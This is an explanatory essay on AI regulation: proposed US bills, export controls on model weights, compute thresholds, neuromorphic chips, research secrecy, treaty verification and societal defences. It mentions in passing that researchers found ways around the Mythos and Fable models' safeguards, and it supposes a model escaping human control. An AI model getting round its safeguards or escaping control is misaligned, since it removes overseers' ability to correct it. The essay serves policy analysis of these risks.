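Three bills in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing system and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government testers inside AI companies to test models even before the companies used them internally. None of the bills had passed by early December, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18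 months. The Act's sponsors also want emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with a narrower trigger. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Independent evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. Imminence would be hard to establish, because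 a test can show that a model would help someone make a weapon but not that anyone is about to try.

The US government has already restricted AI models because of their abilities. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) calls this the first time the United States applied export controls directly to a model's weights, the numbers that make it up. The government let Anthropic release Fable again once the company promised extra safeguards, according to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The government improvised these restrictions, and an executive order from the same month set up a voluntary framework for national security assessments and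 ruled out compulsory licensing before release.

An order like this works only while the developer controls the model. It would have achieved little if Anthropic had already published the weights.

Capability triggers also rely on good tests, and the Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) warns that frontier AI is exposing the limits of today's testing. Someone also has to decide which models to test. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found at least 201 models trained with more than 10^23 operations, which a well-funded agency could probably test. But a training run of that size costs about $94,000 in rented chips. If that were enough to build a dangerous model, far more groups could train one, and many of them would never publish it. A compute threshold would still help as a first filter, but regulators would have to keep lowering it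 and test more models each time.

### Covering new chips before they spread

Regulators could bring brain-inspired chips under export controls while few people use them. The American rules don't cover IBM's NorthPole because its performance per area of silicon is below their threshold. Lowering that threshold would also cover many ordinary chips made on older processes. Adding up the performance of all the chips a customer buys would be more selective. By the export formula, 10,000 NorthPoles have about the same total score as 1,000 H100s, so a large order would stand out even though no single chip would.

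This would still work if chips used less energy, because the score depends on speed. It would be much less effective if training took fewer operations. Ten H100s are equivalent to about 100 NorthPoles, an order small enough to pass as a university's.

Acting early would be easier, since few businesses depend on these chips yet and nobody would have to recall chips already sold. But regulators might pick the wrong technology, because it's unclear which designs, if any, will become useful for training.

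Kashif and colleagues suggest classifying hardware by how easy it is to govern, based on whether a chip's connections stay fixed, keep learning or change through analog states. They also suggest building controls into the chips, such as secure logs and fixed limits on energy use. The logs could work on any design, but a fixed energy limit would allow more computation as chips became more efficient. A chip that needed a tenth of the energy per operation could do ten times as much work under the same limit.

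### Energy per answer and changing connections

The two measurements that Kashif and colleagues propose are meant as alternatives to counting operations. The first, which makers of chips for small devices would have to publish, is the energy used per output on a standard test:

**energy per answer = operations per answer × joules per operation**

Running the same test model on every chip measures the chip but doesn't show what a customer will run on it later. Measuring the customer's own model wouldn't solve the problem, because a low figure could mean either a small model or an efficient chip.

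Energy use could be a misleading measure of an AI system's capability. In IBM's test, the same language model used about 24 millijoules per token on NorthPole and 1,700 on an H100 serving one user, although it was almost equally capable on both. Recognising a handwritten digit on a GPU takes 10 to 30 millijoules, according to figures Kashif and colleagues cite, so a regulator who looked only at energy couldn't distinguish a language model on NorthPole from a harmless digit reader on a GPU.

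The figure would be more useful to analysts who estimate a data centre's computing capacity from its power, because published efficiency figures would keep their estimates accurate for chips on the open market. But regulators would have to extend the requirement to data-centre chips, and a government hiding a new chip wouldn't publish its efficiency.

The second measurement is the share of a system's connections that changed during a given period:

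**share changed = connections changed ÷ all connections**

Many neuromorphic chips can send a signal each time they change a connection, so an inspector could calculate the share of connections that are changing without copying the model. Kashif and colleagues suggest that a low, steady share means the model is mostly frozen, while a sudden rise could indicate learning or tampering. A regulator could then slow or isolate any system whose share exceeded a limit.

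This doesn't measure danger either. A Loihi 2 chip in Intel's Hala Point system has about 110 million connections. If it controlled a household robot, 10 million of them might change as the robot learned the layout of a new home. A model that could already design a pathogen when it was installed would show no change. The signals also don't record how much each connection changed or what the change was for.

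The share could be useful alongside capability tests, because test results apply only to the version of the model tested. A rise in the share would be a reason to test the model again.

### Keeping training methods secret

Cheaper training methods weaken compute controls more than efficient chips do, so one response is to stop the methods from spreading. Companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons. Governments could require companies to guard these methods better, or could restrict what researchers publish.

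A publication ban would be hard to enforce, as the American government found with RSA encryption in the 1970s, and copying a file has become much easier since then. From the New World's *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* argues that restricting hardware is far more feasible, because limits on software or publication would require close surveillance of engineers and researchers. A censor also wouldn't know which papers to stop if, as Byrnes thinks, the important work consists of small experiments that look unimportant.

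Secrecy also hides progress from regulators. The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, therefore recommends nearly the opposite policy. Its *AI 2040* sets out "Plan A", in which the United States and China jointly delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. The plan relies mainly on "total research transparency", which the essay *Total research transparency would be nice* explains. All parties would let each other see all their AI research, so governments could notice a cheaper method and respond to it. The finished models would stay private. Astral Codex Ten reports that the plan would ban training new open-weight models after 2030.

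Everyone else would see the cheaper method too, including anyone running a secret project.

### Restricting research by treaty

Plan A would deal with this by having participating countries heavily limit progress in algorithms and let AI improve mainly through larger training runs. *Additional research for Plan A*, a discussion of the plan's supporting research, explains that it is safer for progress to depend on chips because new algorithms spread to secret projects and chips don't.

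A critic in the same discussion uses the brain to argue that this leaves a gap. The plan's median estimate for a secret project is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of detection. If a human brain performs 10^15 operations per second, one H100 running at its rated 16-bit speed roughly matches it. The project could then run a simulated brain at 100 times normal speed, giving it 25 years of experience in three months. This would take about 340 H100s running at 30% of their rated speed, a tiny fraction of the project's total.

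That assumes someone has discovered how to build such a learner. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replies that sudden breakthroughs requiring far less compute than the frontier have been rare, and that the plan gives no obvious reason to expect more of them. This is a reasonable reading of the record, but the record comes from a period when leading developers could simply buy more chips. A cap on compute would give them, and anyone working in secret, a much stronger reason to look for methods that need less.

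Energy-efficient chips would also make a treaty harder to verify. The secret project estimated in the plan is about the size of SpaceX's Colossus 2. With chips 100 times more efficient, a project that size would need less than 10 megawatts, close to the lowest published estimate of what satellites can readily detect. Inspectors would have to depend on chip records and informants.

No treaty restricts AI research today. In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would allow CAISI, the government's testing centre, to set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

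### Strengthening defences

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues recommend preparing society to withstand dangerous AI. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* similarly argues that open-weight models spread power and encourage innovation but need strong defences against misuse. Such defences don't depend on how a model was trained, so neither kind of efficiency makes them obsolete.

Defense is most promising in software. Epoch AI found that an open model could turn published Firefox fixes into attacks, and delivering updates faster would leave attackers less time to do this. Biological attacks are harder to defend against, but governments can make the necessary materials harder to get. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check each order for sequences from known pathogens.

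Holding back the most capable models gives defenders more time. Astral Codex Ten describes an informal American arrangement in 2026 under which companies "voluntarily" delay a release until they can show the government that their safeguards against hacking are good enough. The same essay predicts that open-weight models will match Fable and Mythos within 6 to 12 months, so the extra time may be short.

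Defence also has limits. Cheaper AI lets attackers make more attempts, and they need only one to succeed. If a model escaped human control, faster software updates might slow it down but wouldn't restore control.

### What to do with a limited period

Lennart Heim, a co-author of several of the papers discussed above, thinks compute controls mainly delay the point at which many people can build a given model. Governments can use the delay to prepare, as can the largest developers, who should still have stronger models. CNAS, an American security think tank, expects a similar pattern, in which rising costs leave only a few companies at the frontier while capabilities spread quickly behind them.

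The length of this period depends on how fast the number of operations needed for training falls. Suppose the period ends when one gaming card can train a model as capable as Grok 4 in a year. By the earlier estimates, that would happen in about 2030 if the number of operations fell tenfold a year, 2036 if it fell threefold, and 2051 if it fell 1.6-fold.

Some of the responses take nearly that long to prepare. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant reporting would take five and a half to eight years to develop and build into enough chips. Work that began in January 2027 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the start of 2035, which is in time at the threefold rate but too late at the tenfold rate. Legislation can be faster, though even the SAFE AI Act has an 18-month delay after it passes.

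It makes sense to start early on the measures that take longest and would still be useful if capable AI became cheap to run, such as better defences and reliable capability tests. A reporting system for data-centre chips also takes years to build, but it loses much of its value once training no longer needs a data centre.

### Would controls have to reach home computers?

If a gaming card could train a dangerous model, compute controls would have to cover gaming cards or stop working. Many people would find controls on gaming cards intolerable. A government could also use them to shut down computing that was merely inconvenient to it. *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* warns that such controls could spread beyond their original purpose, as happens when police get facial recognition to find missing children and then use it for mass surveillance.

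Alexander's essay replies to this objection. Plan A would regulate chip factories, large buyers and data centres. Alexander compares this to US regulation of addictive medicines, which requires manufacturers and pharmacies to register and accept inspections but which most people barely notice. Existing phones and laptops would be exempt, because training one frontier model would take an estimated 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, and nobody could assemble that many in secret. If the production of consumer hardware seemed likely to double, governments could tax it or require chips that can't train AI. Alexander expects that doubling to take until the mid-2030s if there is no AI-driven economic boom.

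This reply depends on training methods improving slowly. If the operations needed fell threefold a year, then in just over six years matching today's frontier model would take only one in every 10,000 to 20,000 of the world's devices. A single year of such progress would have a larger effect than the doubling of hardware that the plan treats as a warning sign. Redesigning consumer chips may also be difficult, because games and AI both rely on multiplying large grids of numbers.

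A different reply is that governments needn't let technology reach that point. They could limit improvements in chips, stop funding research into cheaper training, or allow powerful chips to run only approved software, as game consoles do. None of this would involve searching anyone's home. These limits might work for decades if finding cheaper methods takes large, well-funded teams, because governments could watch a fairly small number of companies. If a few people with ten chips can find them, as Byrnes fears, governments would have to watch individual researchers, which is the kind of surveillance the critics object to.
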